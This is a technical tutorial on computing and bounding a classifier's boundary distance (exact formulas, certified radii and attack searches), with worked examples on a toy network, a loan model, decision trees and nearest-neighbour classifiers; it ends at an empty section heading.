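# How far an input is from a model's decision boundary: methods of measurement and what they guarantee

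## Categories, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into ships and planes. A flip occurs when a change to an input makes the model choose a different category. The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that produces a flip. This distance matters when inputs are noisy or somebody has a motive to alter them. A medical measurement has some instrument error, and a classification that flips within that error deserves little trust. A spammer wants the smallest rewording that gets a message past the filter. The distance is easy to define but, for most neural networks, very hard to compute. Most methods therefore give a weaker result, either a change that produces a flip but may not be the smallest, or a guarantee that no change below a certain size produces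 one.

### From scores to categories

A classifier usually computes scores and derives the category from them. A neural network for ten kinds of object computes ten scores, also called logits, and predicts the category with the highest one. Many networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People read the largest of these as the model's confidence. Softmax keeps the scores in order, so it doesn't change the prediction.

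A regression model outputs a quantity, but a cut-off turns it into a classifier. A lender might refuse every applicant whose predicted chance of default exceeds 10 percent. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes malware detectors this way. The detector computes a continuous function g(x) and classifies a file as legitimate if g(x) is below zero and as malicious otherwise.

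The score margin is the winning category's score minus the runner-up's or, for a regression model, the output minus the cut-off. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which this margin is zero. With many categories, the nearest part of the boundary may be a tie between the winner and any other category, so *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) searches for the nearest tie with each one separately and keeps the smallest distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, also require that no third score is higher at the tie. Without that condition, a search could stop where two losing categories tie.

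### Measuring a change

The analyst must choose which changes to the input to allow, and these make up the perturbation set. For images, a common choice is every change that moves each pixel value by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a change. For the change (0.3, −0.4) to an input with two features, the l0 norm counts the altered features and gives 2. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves its l0 size the same. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, which gives 0.7. The l2 norm is ordinary length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4. Sizes in different norms are not comparable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a size of about 0.03 in l-infinity and 1.74 in l2. The choice of norm depends on the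 application. Biggio and colleagues argue that the measure should reflect the effort or loss an alteration causes the attacker, for instance the number of words a spammer can replace before the message loses its meaning.

The altered input must also be a possible input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, required every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. In PDF files, an attacker can often add content but cannot remove it, so some features can only go up. With these pieces in place the definition is:

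boundary distance of x = the smallest ‖d‖ such that x + d is a valid input and has a different category from x

Whether there is a smallest change that flips the category depends on how ties are broken. If ties go to the other category, a change that lands exactly on the boundary flips it. If ties go to the present category, the change must go slightly beyond the boundary. No smallest such change exists, so the distance is the limit that these changes approach. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary avoid the problem by measuring to the tie itself.

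*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) also defines the distance as the largest radius around x within which the category stays constant. The two definitions are equivalent, and each suggests a way to estimate the distance. Finding an input with a different category gives an upper bound, while proving that no such input exists within a given radius gives a lower bound.

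Boundary distance has many other names, including input margin, minimum distortion and robust radius. *DeepFool* (2015) calls it the robustness of the classifier at a point. An altered input that causes an error is usually called an adversarial example, but the definition of boundary distance doesn't refer to the correct answer. If the model misclassifies the original input, the nearest change of label may well correct the error.

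### Two inputs with the same score

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

m(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.5

Each max(0, ·) is a hidden unit that passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The output m is the score margin, category A's score minus category B's. The network assigns A when m is positive and B otherwise.

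The inputs P = (1, 0) and Q = (−1, 0) both give m = 0.5. At P both units output 1 and these outputs cancel, while at Q both units output 0. The two-category version of softmax converts 0.5 to 62 percent confidence, so the two decisions look equally secure from the output alone.

Around P both units are active and m simplifies to 2·x2 + 0.5, so lowering x2 by 0.25 brings m to zero and changes the category to B. Around Q neither unit is active, and small movements in any direction leave m at 0.5. The margin starts to fall only where x1 − x2 is positive and x1 + x2 is still negative. There m = 0.5 − (x1 − x2), which reaches zero on the line x1 − x2 = 0.5. At Q the difference x1 − x2 is −1, so it has to rise by 1.5. The shortest route raises x1 by 0.75 and lowers x2 by 0.75, reaching (−0.25, −0.75) after a distance of 0.75 × √2 ≈ 1.06.

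| Norm | Boundary distance at P | Boundary distance at Q |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1 | 1 |
| l1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| l2 | 0.25 | about 1.06 |
| l-infinity | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Q is thus about four times as far from the boundary as P in l2, three times as far in l-infinity, and the same distance in l0, because changing x2 alone can flip either point's class. The rules about valid inputs can matter even more than the norm. If x2 could only increase, like the PDF features above, no valid change would flip either point's class, and both distances would be infinite.

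A score margin is measured in output units, which have no fixed relation to distance in the input space. Multiplying m by ten would raise the confidence at both points above 99 percent without moving the boundary. So a high score or confidence is not, by itself, evidence that an input is far from the boundary.

The score margin may still rank inputs correctly by their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a cut-off on the margin can separate near inputs from far ones, for every choice of distance threshold, only if margin and distance rank all inputs identically. For example, at a threshold of 0.5 in l2 distance, P counts as near and Q as far, but both have a score margin of 0.5, so no cut-off on the margin can separate them. Limiting the network's slope does not guarantee that the rankings match. It caps the score margin an input can have at a given distance, but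 an input far from the boundary can still have a small margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues then estimated l-infinity distances for 10,000 test images on each of a range of image classifiers, nearly all of which had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on inputs altered to cause errors. For most of these models, ranking images by score margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by distance, with rank correlations of up to 0.86. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), 0.86 means that about 93 percent of pairs of images stand in the same order. Two models had a much weaker correlation, which could not be detected from the scores without measuring distances. Ngnawé and colleagues also doubt that the comparison means much for models without adversarial training, because practically every image lies close to the boundary in those models. The score margin is therefore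 a reasonable substitute for distance only on models where someone has checked that the two rankings agree.

### Exact distances, bounds and probabilities

An exact distance is the best result an analysis can return. It is feasible to compute for some families of model, including linear ones, and for networks as small as the example. For a linear model, it equals the score margin divided by a norm of the weights.

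The size of any known flip is an upper bound on the distance. Moving Q straight down produces a flip at (−1, −1.5), a change of size 1.5, so the true distance is at most 1.5. Upper bounds can also be loose in practice. For one image, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared their own search for the nearest tie with a common kind of search, which looks for the most convincing error within a fixed distance, here 0.5. The common search found a flip at 0.494, and theirs found a tie at 0.178. The 0.178 is still an upper bound, because they cannot rule out a nearer tie.

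A certified radius is a size within which no flip exists, either by proof or with a stated statistical confidence. The steepest slope of m anywhere is 2 per unit of l2 distance, so a margin of 0.5 cannot fall to zero over a distance shorter than 0.25. This argument certifies a radius of 0.25 at both points. At P that happens to be the exact distance, while at Q it is less than a quarter of it. For Q, in l2, the results line up as follows:

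```
0         0.25                            1.06              1.5
|---------|-------------------------------|-----------------|----->
          certified                       true              upper
          radius                          distance          bound
```

Without the exact calculation, an observer would know only that the distance lies between 0.25 and 1.5. A better search lowers the upper bound, and a better proof raises the lower bound. If a certified radius exceeds an upper bound for the same input, norm and perturbation set, one of the two computations contains an error.

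A flip probability measures how often a random change produces a flip, rather than how large a change is needed. If each coordinate of P moves by a random amount, uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, one change in four produces a flip. At Q, no change in that range does, but one in 32 does if the range widens to between −1 and 1. These numbers are shares of the possible changes, not sizes, so they can't be placed on the number line. A run of random changes without a flip doesn't certify anything either. Twenty draws from the wider range around Q would, more often than not, contain no flip, although the nearest one is only 0.75 away in l-infinity.

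### Sensitivity analysis and the early work

Some early work on boundaries was called sensitivity analysis, a term that in statistics and engineering usually means dividing the variation in a model's output among its inputs. If x1 and x2 vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, then x2 alone accounts for two thirds of the variance of m, x1 alone for none of it, and their interaction for the remaining third. This breakdown helps someone decide which input to measure more carefully, but it describes the whole range of inputs and doesn't show whether P or Q is close to a flip.

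Engelbrecht gave the phrase a meaning closer to boundary distance in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks* (1999) and in a paper on the same method, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Boundaries*. He defined a boundary as a place where a small change to an input switches the output from one class to another. He used the slope of the output as a "measure of closeness to boundaries" because the output unit in these networks follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest where the decision is in doubt. In one test, he trained a network to recognise points inside a circle of radius 0.5, and the slopes peaked at about −0.45 and 0.48, close to the true edges.

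Engelbrecht's measure ranks inputs but does not give distances, and it can fail where a network is flat. If the example network has an S-shaped output, the slope at (−0.1, 0) is zero, so the measure would place that point far from the boundary. But its l2 distance is only 0.42, while the point (1, 0.5), which has a clear slope, is farther away at 0.75.

Other modern terms also have forerunners. Oh and Lee (1995), in *Sensitivity analysis of single hidden-layer neural networks with threshold functions*, derived the probability that input errors invert an output neuron, which would now be called a flip probability. Alvarez (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Result in Binary Decision Trees*, computed the distance from a case to a tree's decision surface to show users how sensitive their result was.

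Two papers of 2013 brought the subject to a wider audience. Szegedy and colleagues are usually credited with first observing that tiny changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), Biggio and colleagues observed the phenomenon independently, and research on evading spam filters is much older than either paper. That older work dealt with linear classifiers and a few other simple boundary shapes. Biggio and colleagues extended it to nonlinear models by following the slope of the model's score downhill, and showed that this method could easily evade PDF malware detectors.

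Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance and looked for the lowest score within it, because a defender can catch an input that has barely crossed the boundary by shifting the cut-off a little. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose the new category in advance and looked for the smallest l2 change that reaches it. The size of that change is the boundary distance for that category. They described the exact calculation as hard in general and used an approximate search.

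That search succeeded on every image they tried, usually with changes that a person can hardly see. It also showed that the nearest change that flips a model's answer can be much smaller than a typical random change that does so. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (the l2 size divided by 28, the square root of the number of pixels) made it misread every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

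## Models whose boundary distance can be computed exactly

Szegedy and colleagues had to use an approximate search, but the distance can be computed exactly for several simpler kinds of model. The calculation takes one division for a linear model, one pass over the leaves for a single decision tree, and a series of standard optimisation problems for a nearest-neighbour classifier. For models that add up the outputs of many trees, exact calculation is only sometimes practical, because it can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to more than an hour per input.

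### Linear models

A linear model gives an input x the score s(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight and b is a constant. With a cut-off t, the score margin is m = s(x) − t. A change d to the input alters the score by w·d, whatever the starting point. The margin becomes zero when w·d = −m, so the boundary distance is the size of the smallest d that satisfies this equation.

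Suppose the margin is positive. In l2, a change of a given length lowers the score most when it points directly against w. Each unit of length then takes ‖w‖2, the ordinary length of w, off the score, so the change needs a length of m/‖w‖2. In l-infinity, all features can move by the same amount at once, each in the direction that lowers the score, and their effects add up to the sum of the absolute weights. In l1, the features share one budget, so the best use of it is to spend everything on the feature with the largest weight. All three cases follow one formula:

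boundary distance = |m| / ‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·d over all changes d of size 1

Mathematicians call ‖w‖* the dual norm of the weights.

| Norm of the change | Divide the margin by | Nearest flip |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 norm of w | moves features in proportion to their weights |
| l-infinity | l1 norm of w (sum of absolute weights) | moves every feature by the same amount |
| l1 | l-infinity norm of w (largest absolute weight) | moves only the feature with the largest weight |

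The l0 norm has no such formula. If the features are unbounded, changing any single feature with a non-zero weight can flip the predicted class, so the l0 distance is 1.

When a linear model has more than two categories, each category has its own weights. The distance from the input to a tie between the predicted category and another is the difference between their scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. The boundary distance is the smallest of these distances. No third category can score higher at that nearest tie, because its own tie with the predicted category would then be closer to the input.

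*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) defines the l2 distance of a linear model in the same way, and extends it to neural networks by replacing each network with its linear approximation at the input. The resulting distance can be badly wrong if the boundary lies outside the region where the approximation holds. In the two-input network of the previous section, the approximation gives the exact l2 distance of 0.25 at P. At Q the network is flat, so the approximation has no boundary and gives an infinite distance, although the true distance is about 1.06.

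The formula also covers logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The curve always rises, so a cut-off of p on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, on the score. A lender that refuses applicants with a default risk above 10 percent therefore uses a score cut-off of about −2.20. An applicant with a predicted risk of 5 percent has a score of −2.94 and a margin of 0.75. The distance to the boundary is this margin, rather than the gap of five percentage points, divided by the dual norm.

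Any regression model g with a cut-off t can be treated as a two-category classifier with margin g(x) − t. If g isn't linear, dividing the margin by the norm of the weights no longer gives the distance to the boundary, but the search and proof methods designed for classifiers still apply unchanged.

### A loan application close to the cut-off

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear regression and approves those who score 1.0 or above:

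s = 0.5 + 0.02 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 0.8 × debt ratio + 0.05 × years in job

An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and three years in her job scores 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.05, which is 0.05 above the cut-off. With the other features unchanged, her score would fall to the cut-off if her income were 2.5 ($2,500) lower, her debt ratio were 0.0625 higher, or her time in the job were one year shorter. A score of exactly 1.0 is still approved, so she would be refused only if the change were slightly larger.

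To combine the features into one distance, the analyst needs a common unit. A usual choice is each feature's standard deviation across applicants. If the standard deviations are 20 for income, 0.2 for the debt ratio and 5 for years in the job, the weights per standard deviation are 0.4, −0.16 and 0.25. Their l2 norm is 0.498, their l1 norm is 0.81 and their l-infinity norm is 0.4.

| Norm of the change | Distance in standard deviations | Nearest flip |
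|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0.100 | income down $1,610, debt ratio up 0.006, three months less in the job |
| l-infinity | 0.062 | income down $1,230, debt ratio up 0.012, just under four months less in the job |
| l1 | 0.125 | income down $2,500 |

Without the conversion, the l2 distance adds squared dollars, a squared ratio and squared years. In the raw units above, the distance is 0.0624, and the nearest flip is almost entirely a 0.062 rise in the debt ratio. Income falls by less than two dollars and time in the job by a day and a half. Measured in standard deviations, this change has a size of 0.31, three times the minimum in those units. If the lender records the debt ratio as a percentage instead, the raw distance for the same model and applicant rises to 0.92, and the nearest flip is mostly a ten-month reduction in time in the job.

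Measuring distance in standard deviations removes this dependence on units, but it is still a choice of scale. A lender with a more varied pool of applicants would compute a smaller distance for the same person and the same model.

All these distances describe how the score responds to its inputs and leave out the regression's prediction error. Suppose the score predicts a later measure of repayment, and actual outcomes scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2 (the residual standard deviation). The applicant's margin of 0.05 is then a quarter of that standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the chance that her true outcome falls below 1.0 is about 40 percent. Halving the model's weights and raising its constant so that she still scores 1.05 would double every distance in the table, but the chance would stay the same if the residual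 standard deviation were still 0.2. The distance is therefore relevant to a lender who worries that she misstated her income, while one who worries that the prediction is off needs the residual standard deviation.

### Fixed, whole-number and linked features

The division assumes that every feature can move freely and independently, which is rarely true of facts about a person. Some restrictions are easy to include. For example, a fixed feature is left out of the norm. If time in the job cannot change, the applicant's l2 distance rises from 0.100 to 0.116. The result is the same if time in the job can only increase, because an increase raises her score and can't contribute to a refusal. Upper and lower limits on the features make no difference as long as the nearest point where the decision flips lies within them. If it doesn't, the analyst has to solve a small optimisation problem instead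 of dividing.

Whole-number features can make a category more stable than the formula suggests. If the lender records only completed years, losing one year brings the applicant to exactly 1.0, which is still an approval, so she would have to lose two for the decision to change. With many whole-number features, rounding the nearest input that changes the decision to permitted values may produce one that no longer changes it, or one that is farther away than necessary. An exact answer therefore requires a search over combinations of permitted values.

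Linked features can have the opposite effect. The debt ratio in this example is debt divided by income, so the applicant owes $20,000. If her income falls while her debt stays the same, her ratio rises, and both changes lower her score. With income in thousands of dollars, she reaches the cut-off when 0.02 × income − 0.8 × 20/income = 0.35, which gives an income of about $38,360, a fall of about $1,640. An analysis that treats the two features as independent gives $2,500, which overstates how much income she can lose by about half.

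### From distance to the cost of a change

A rejected applicant may also want to know the nearest input that the model would approve. Someone with an income of 35, a debt ratio of 0.5 and three years in the job scores 0.95 and is refused, but would be approved with an income of 37.5. This altered input is called a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. If the change is feasible and not too hard for the person to make, it is also recourse. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) credits the question to Wachter and colleagues (2018), whose search works on any kind of model, and to Ustun and colleagues (2019), who treated linear models, among others.

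Recourse goes further than the legal duties that Hossain and colleagues mention. A US lender must give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the decision, and the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk system, such as a credit scorer, was used in a decision about them. But a reason such as "debt ratio too high" doesn't tell the applicant how far the ratio would have to fall.

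Recourse methods replace the norm with a cost. Hossain and colleagues measure the cost of changing a feature by the shift in percentile rank, so a raise that moves someone past 6 percent of the population costs 0.06. Some features cannot change, and others can change in only one direction. The analyst also chooses how to combine costs. Under an additive cost, which works like the l1 norm, raising income and reducing debt costs more than doing either alone. A max-type cost, which works like the l-infinity norm, counts only the most costly change, so the others add nothing. The rejected applicant above needs 0.05 more points, the same margin by which the approved applicant passed. With costs in standard deviations, the minimum cost of approval is 0.125 under the additive rule and 0.062 under the max-type rule, so an applicant with a budget of 0.1 has recourse only under the max-type rule.

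Even a sensible-looking scale can misstate how difficult a change is. One standard scale smooths the percentile ranks, and on a census data set it rated the difficulty of raising capital gains from 0 to 1 at 0.0003. Because such changes were rated so easy, nearly everyone seemed to have recourse. Under one model, 99.9 percent of people were either already accepted or could be accepted through changes rated easy enough, and Hossain and colleagues excluded the figure from their comparison.

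The share of rejected people who have recourse also depends on how the model was trained. Hossain and colleagues examined tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, built with the libraries XGBoost and LightGBM. Their search found recourse for 9 to 73 percent of rejected people, depending on the test. On a credit data set from the scoring company FICO, with an additive budget of 0.1, an XGBoost model was 72.8 percent accurate, and 9 percent of the people it rejected had recourse. A model they trained to provide recourse was 71.9 percent accurate, and 91 percent of the people it rejected had recourse. These results come from public data sets and simulated deployments, and they don't show whether real applicants could make the changes needed to reverse the model's decision.

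Recourse needs only one feasible change to the input that flips the model's decision, so an upper bound on the distance is useful. A robustness claim requires a certified radius or an exact distance, because it must show that no change within a given size flips the decision.

### Single decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions about single features and assigns a category at the end of each path, called a leaf. The following tree approves the first loan applicant, with her income of 40, debt ratio of 0.5 and three years in the job:

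```
income at most 36?
  yes: debt ratio at most 0.56?   yes: approve    no: refuse
  no:  years in job at most 1?    yes: refuse     no: approve
```

Each question in a decision tree limits the range of only one feature, so the inputs that end at a given leaf form a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses these boxes to compute the exact boundary distance. For each leaf whose category differs from the input's, the method calculates how far each feature must move to enter the leaf's box, which is zero for features already in range. The norm of these movements is the distance to the box, and the smallest distance over all such leaves is the boundary distance.

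Two leaves of the example tree are labelled "refuse". To reach the first, the applicant's income must fall by 4 (0.2 standard deviations) and her debt ratio must rise by 0.06 (0.3 standard deviations). To reach the second, her time in the job must be two years shorter (0.4 standard deviations). The first leaf is nearer in l-infinity (0.3 versus 0.4) and l2 (0.36 versus 0.4), but the second is nearer in l1 (0.4 versus 0.5). The computation grows in proportion to the size of the tree, so the exact distance is easy to compute even for a large single tree.

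### Tree ensembles

Most tree models in use are ensembles. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, while gradient boosting adds up the outputs of trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the total of those leaves' values decides the category. Changing the category requires a combination of leaves whose total is on the other side of the cut-off and whose boxes overlap, since otherwise no single input could reach them all.

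The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of leaves. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 10^90. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for a general tree ensemble, finding the nearest input that changes the prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With few features, many combinations are impossible and the problem becomes manageable. Chen and colleagues show that with two features, the computation for the same hundred trees grows only with the square of the total number of leaves.

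Exact methods for tree ensembles represent each question in each tree with a yes-or-no variable and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. The survey *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) contrasts this approach with heuristic searches, which can miss the worst case. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

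Chen and colleagues therefore also developed a faster method that gives a certified radius. To check whether any change of up to a given size can flip the category, it works as follows:

1. Discard every leaf whose box lies out of reach of the allowed changes.
2. Put the trees into small groups, and list the combinations of leaves within each group whose boxes overlap.
3. Take the combination from each group that does most to flip the category, and add these up, ignoring whether the boxes of different groups overlap.
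4. If even this total stays on the original side of the cut-off, no flip exists within that size.

Step 2 relies on the fact that if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common point. This isn't true of discs, since three discs can overlap in pairs without having a point in common. Step 3 can overestimate the danger but never underestimate it, so the result is a valid certificate. Repeating the check for different sizes finds the largest one that passes.

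Two one-question trees show why the grouping matters. Suppose one adds 1.5 to the score if income is above 38 and subtracts 1 otherwise, while the other adds 1.5 if income is at most 42 and subtracts 1 otherwise. At an income of 40 the total is 3, and with a cut-off of zero no income changes the decision, because the lowest possible total is 0.5. Analysing the trees separately certifies a radius of only 2, because each tree can reach −1 once income may move by slightly more than that. Grouping them rules out this combination, since income can't be both at most 38 and above 42.

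Chen and colleagues compared this certified radius with exact l-infinity distances from a mixed-integer solver, and with the distances to prediction-changing inputs found by a search that uses only the model's decisions. They scaled all features from 0 to 1. The table gives averages per input for some of their gradient-boosted models.

| Data | Flip found by search | Exact distance | Certified radius | Time for exact distance | Time for certified radius |
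|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Spam web pages | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 6 min | 5 s |
| MNIST, trained to resist changes | 0.367 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 10 min | 13 s |

For the slowest cases, including HIGGS and MNIST, the exact method was run on 50 inputs instead of 500, so those rows compare slightly different samples. Across all the data sets, the certified radius was between 66 and 100 percent of the exact distance. The search did much worse on some models. On the spam data, the average change it found that flipped the model's answer was about 35 times as large as the true minimum, which would make the model seem far more robust than it was. Training can also make a large difference. Changing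 each pixel by up to about three of the 255 brightness steps is enough to flip the ordinary digit model's answer, while the model trained to resist changes tolerates about 67.

The method accepts any range of allowed changes for each feature, so it can handle features that are fixed or can change in only one direction without extra difficulty. Chen and colleagues also varied one feature at a time while holding the others constant, to find features that can't change the predicted category on their own. On the digit images, they identified individual pixels that could take any value without changing the prediction.

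These times date from 2019. More recent work has made the problem easier in some settings, though the worst case remains hard. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, an exact program took between 0.9 and 4.1 seconds per person to determine whether a change within the allowed limit would flip the decision, for ensembles of 100 trees on data sets of at most 51 features. A heuristic search took about 2 to 10 milliseconds. They also ran the exact program on about 35,000 rejected people to see what the faster methods missed. On the models they had trained for recourse, such a change existed for 79 percent of these people. The search found one for 77 percent, and a certifier that works without a solver proved that one existed for 57 percent. The search missed few flips here, unlike the search in the spam example.

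Another approach is to train ensembles that are easy to check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) does this by restricting the trees during training. It reports that checking 500 images of clothing took 4 seconds at the largest change tested, roughly a thousandth of the time an older tool needed on a conventional ensemble of the same size. Such a check only decides whether any change up to a fixed size flips the prediction. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), this can be much easier than finding the smallest change that flips it, and the training method affects how long either takes.

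Some recent methods for tree ensembles measure something similar to boundary distance, but not the distance itself. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole input space into cells within which the output is constant, then counts the cells from which a change in chosen features alone, such as race or gender, can shift the output by more than a set amount. The count is useful for detecting unequal treatment anywhere in the model, but it includes each cell once, however many people fall into it, and doesn't measure how close a particular applicant is to a different decision. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) certifies both classifications and regression errors, but it measures changes by the paths that inputs take through the trees. A tiny change in income can switch an input to a different path, so a radius in these units can't be converted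 into dollars or years.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and assigns each new input a category by majority vote among the k closest. When k = 1, the input gets the category of the single closest example. In that case, the points equally far from two stored examples form a flat surface halfway between them, and the decision boundary consists of pieces of such surfaces.

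The shortest path from an input to a nearest neighbor classifier's decision boundary may not lie on the straight line to a stored example of another category. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that searching only along such lines can overestimate the distance by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a classifier has stored two examples of category A, at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and one of category B, at (4, 0). The input (0, 3) is closest to (0, 0), so it belongs to A. A point belongs to B if it is closer to (4, 0) than to either A example, which requires a first coordinate above 2 and a second below 2. The nearest point on the edge of that region is (2, 2), at a distance of √5 ≈ 2.24 from the input. The straight line from the input to (4, 0) reaches the region at a distance of 2.5.

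The inputs that are closer to one particular B example than to every A example satisfy a list of linear conditions. Finding the one nearest to the given input in l2 distance is a convex quadratic program, which computers solve reliably and fast. Wang and colleagues solve one such program for each stored example of another category and keep the smallest distance, which is the exact boundary distance.

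The same geometry gives a quick certified radius. For an input z, an example a of its own category and an example b of another, the distance to the surface halfway between a and b is:

(‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖)

To end up closer to b than to any example of its own category, the input has to cross every surface that separates b from those examples, so it has to travel at least as far as the most distant surface. In the worked example, the two surfaces are 2 and 1 away, so the certified radius is 2. With several examples of other categories, the certified radius is the smallest of the values computed for each.

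For each image in a set of handwritten digits, about 54,000 stored examples belong to other categories. Wang and colleagues used bounds like this one to rule out most of them in advance, leaving an average of 2.5 quadratic programs per image. For 100 correctly classified digits, the exact l2 distance averaged 1.491, the quick certified radius 1.370 and the straight-line result 1.851. The exact calculation took about 178 seconds for all 100 images, and 8.3 seconds per image in a separate test without parallel processing.

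Larger values of k are harder, because the method has to consider combinations of neighbours. On a task with only two digits, Wang and colleagues' upper bound was 10 percent above their certified radius for k = 1 and 73 percent above it for k = 9. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that if the classifier and the size of the change both use l2, an exact method exists that runs in polynomial time for any fixed k. The exponent grows with k, and they give strong evidence that no method can avoid such growth. If both use l1, or if all features are yes-or-no and distance counts the features that differ, the problem is NP-complete. The halfway surface between two examples is flat in l2 but can have corners in l1, so the linear conditions no longer apply. These conditions depend on the distance the classifier uses to find neighbours, so if that distance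 is l2, an analyst can still measure changes in l1 or l-infinity with linear programming, as Wang and colleagues point out.

NP-complete problems can still be solved at practical sizes. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes. In one of their examples, the smallest change that made the classifier label a black-and-white image of a 4 as a 9 involved 13 of its 784 pixels.

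With exact distances, robust accuracy can also be computed exactly. Wang and colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with a small neural network on handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On unchanged images, the network was more accurate, at 98.9 percent against 96.6. Under the worst allowed changes, the nearest-neighbour classifier was correct on exactly 73 percent of the images. A search for harmful changes brought the network's accuracy down to 18 percent, and the verification method couldn't guarantee a correct answer on any image, so the network's robust accuracy was between 0 and 18 percent. Wang and colleagues don't recommend nearest-neighbour classifiers as a general replacement, because these classify more complex images poorly even without any changes.

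## Searching a neural network for the nearest flip

Calculating the exact distance takes too long for most neural networks, so analysts search for a small change that flips the category and report its size as an upper bound on the distance. Researchers call these searches attacks because finding the nearest flip is the same calculation as finding the smallest change that fools the model.

### The first-order estimate

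The cheapest estimate is the linear approximation from the previous section. The gradient of the score margin, ∇m(x), lists how fast the margin changes with each feature at x, and it takes the place of the weights:

estimated distance = |m(x)| / ‖∇m(x)‖*

As before, ‖·‖* is the dual norm. At P = (1, 0) in the two-input network, where the gradient is (0, 2), the estimate equals the exact l2 distance of 0.25. In general, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the slope can change between the input and the boundary. The CLEVER estimate, covered later with the slope bounds, therefore samples slopes at many points around the input.

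Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared the first-order estimate with the nearest flips found by a slower search, using a network that separates ships from planes. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. Moving along the gradient direction until the category changed was much more accurate, giving a distance that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the nearest flip found. For 7 percent of the images, though, this line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

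### DeepFool

DeepFool repeats the first-order estimate, taking a step each time. For two categories and l2 changes, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score margin m and its gradient ∇m at the current point.
2. Treat the network as linear and step to the nearest point where the linear margin is zero. The step is −m·∇m / ‖∇m‖².
3. If the category hasn't changed, return to step 1 from the new point.
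4. Enlarge the total change slightly, so that it crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it. *DeepFool* used 2 percent.

With more than two categories, the method computes the first-order distance to a tie between the original category and each of the others, then steps towards the nearest tie. Using a different norm changes only the formula for the step.

From P, the first step goes straight down by 0.25 and reaches the boundary. From R = (0.1, 0), where the margin and gradient are the same as at P, the first step leads to (0.1, −0.25). One of the two hidden units has switched off there, and the margin is still 0.15. A second step, now diagonal, reaches the boundary at (0.175, −0.325). The total change is 0.33 long, but the nearest boundary point, (0.25, −0.25), is 0.29 from R. DeepFool's result is 14 percent too large because it picks the best step for the current slope each time and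 never corrects earlier steps. *DeepFool* acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

DeepFool was nevertheless a large improvement in 2015. On one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the changes it found to flip the classification averaged 2.3 percent of the image's length and took 1.1 seconds per image to find. The method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4 percent and took more than 50 seconds per image. On GoogLeNet, a network for larger photographs, DeepFool averaged 0.19 percent, while a simpler method that moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step needed changes of 4.7 percent to flip nine images in ten.

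### Flat regions and gradient masking

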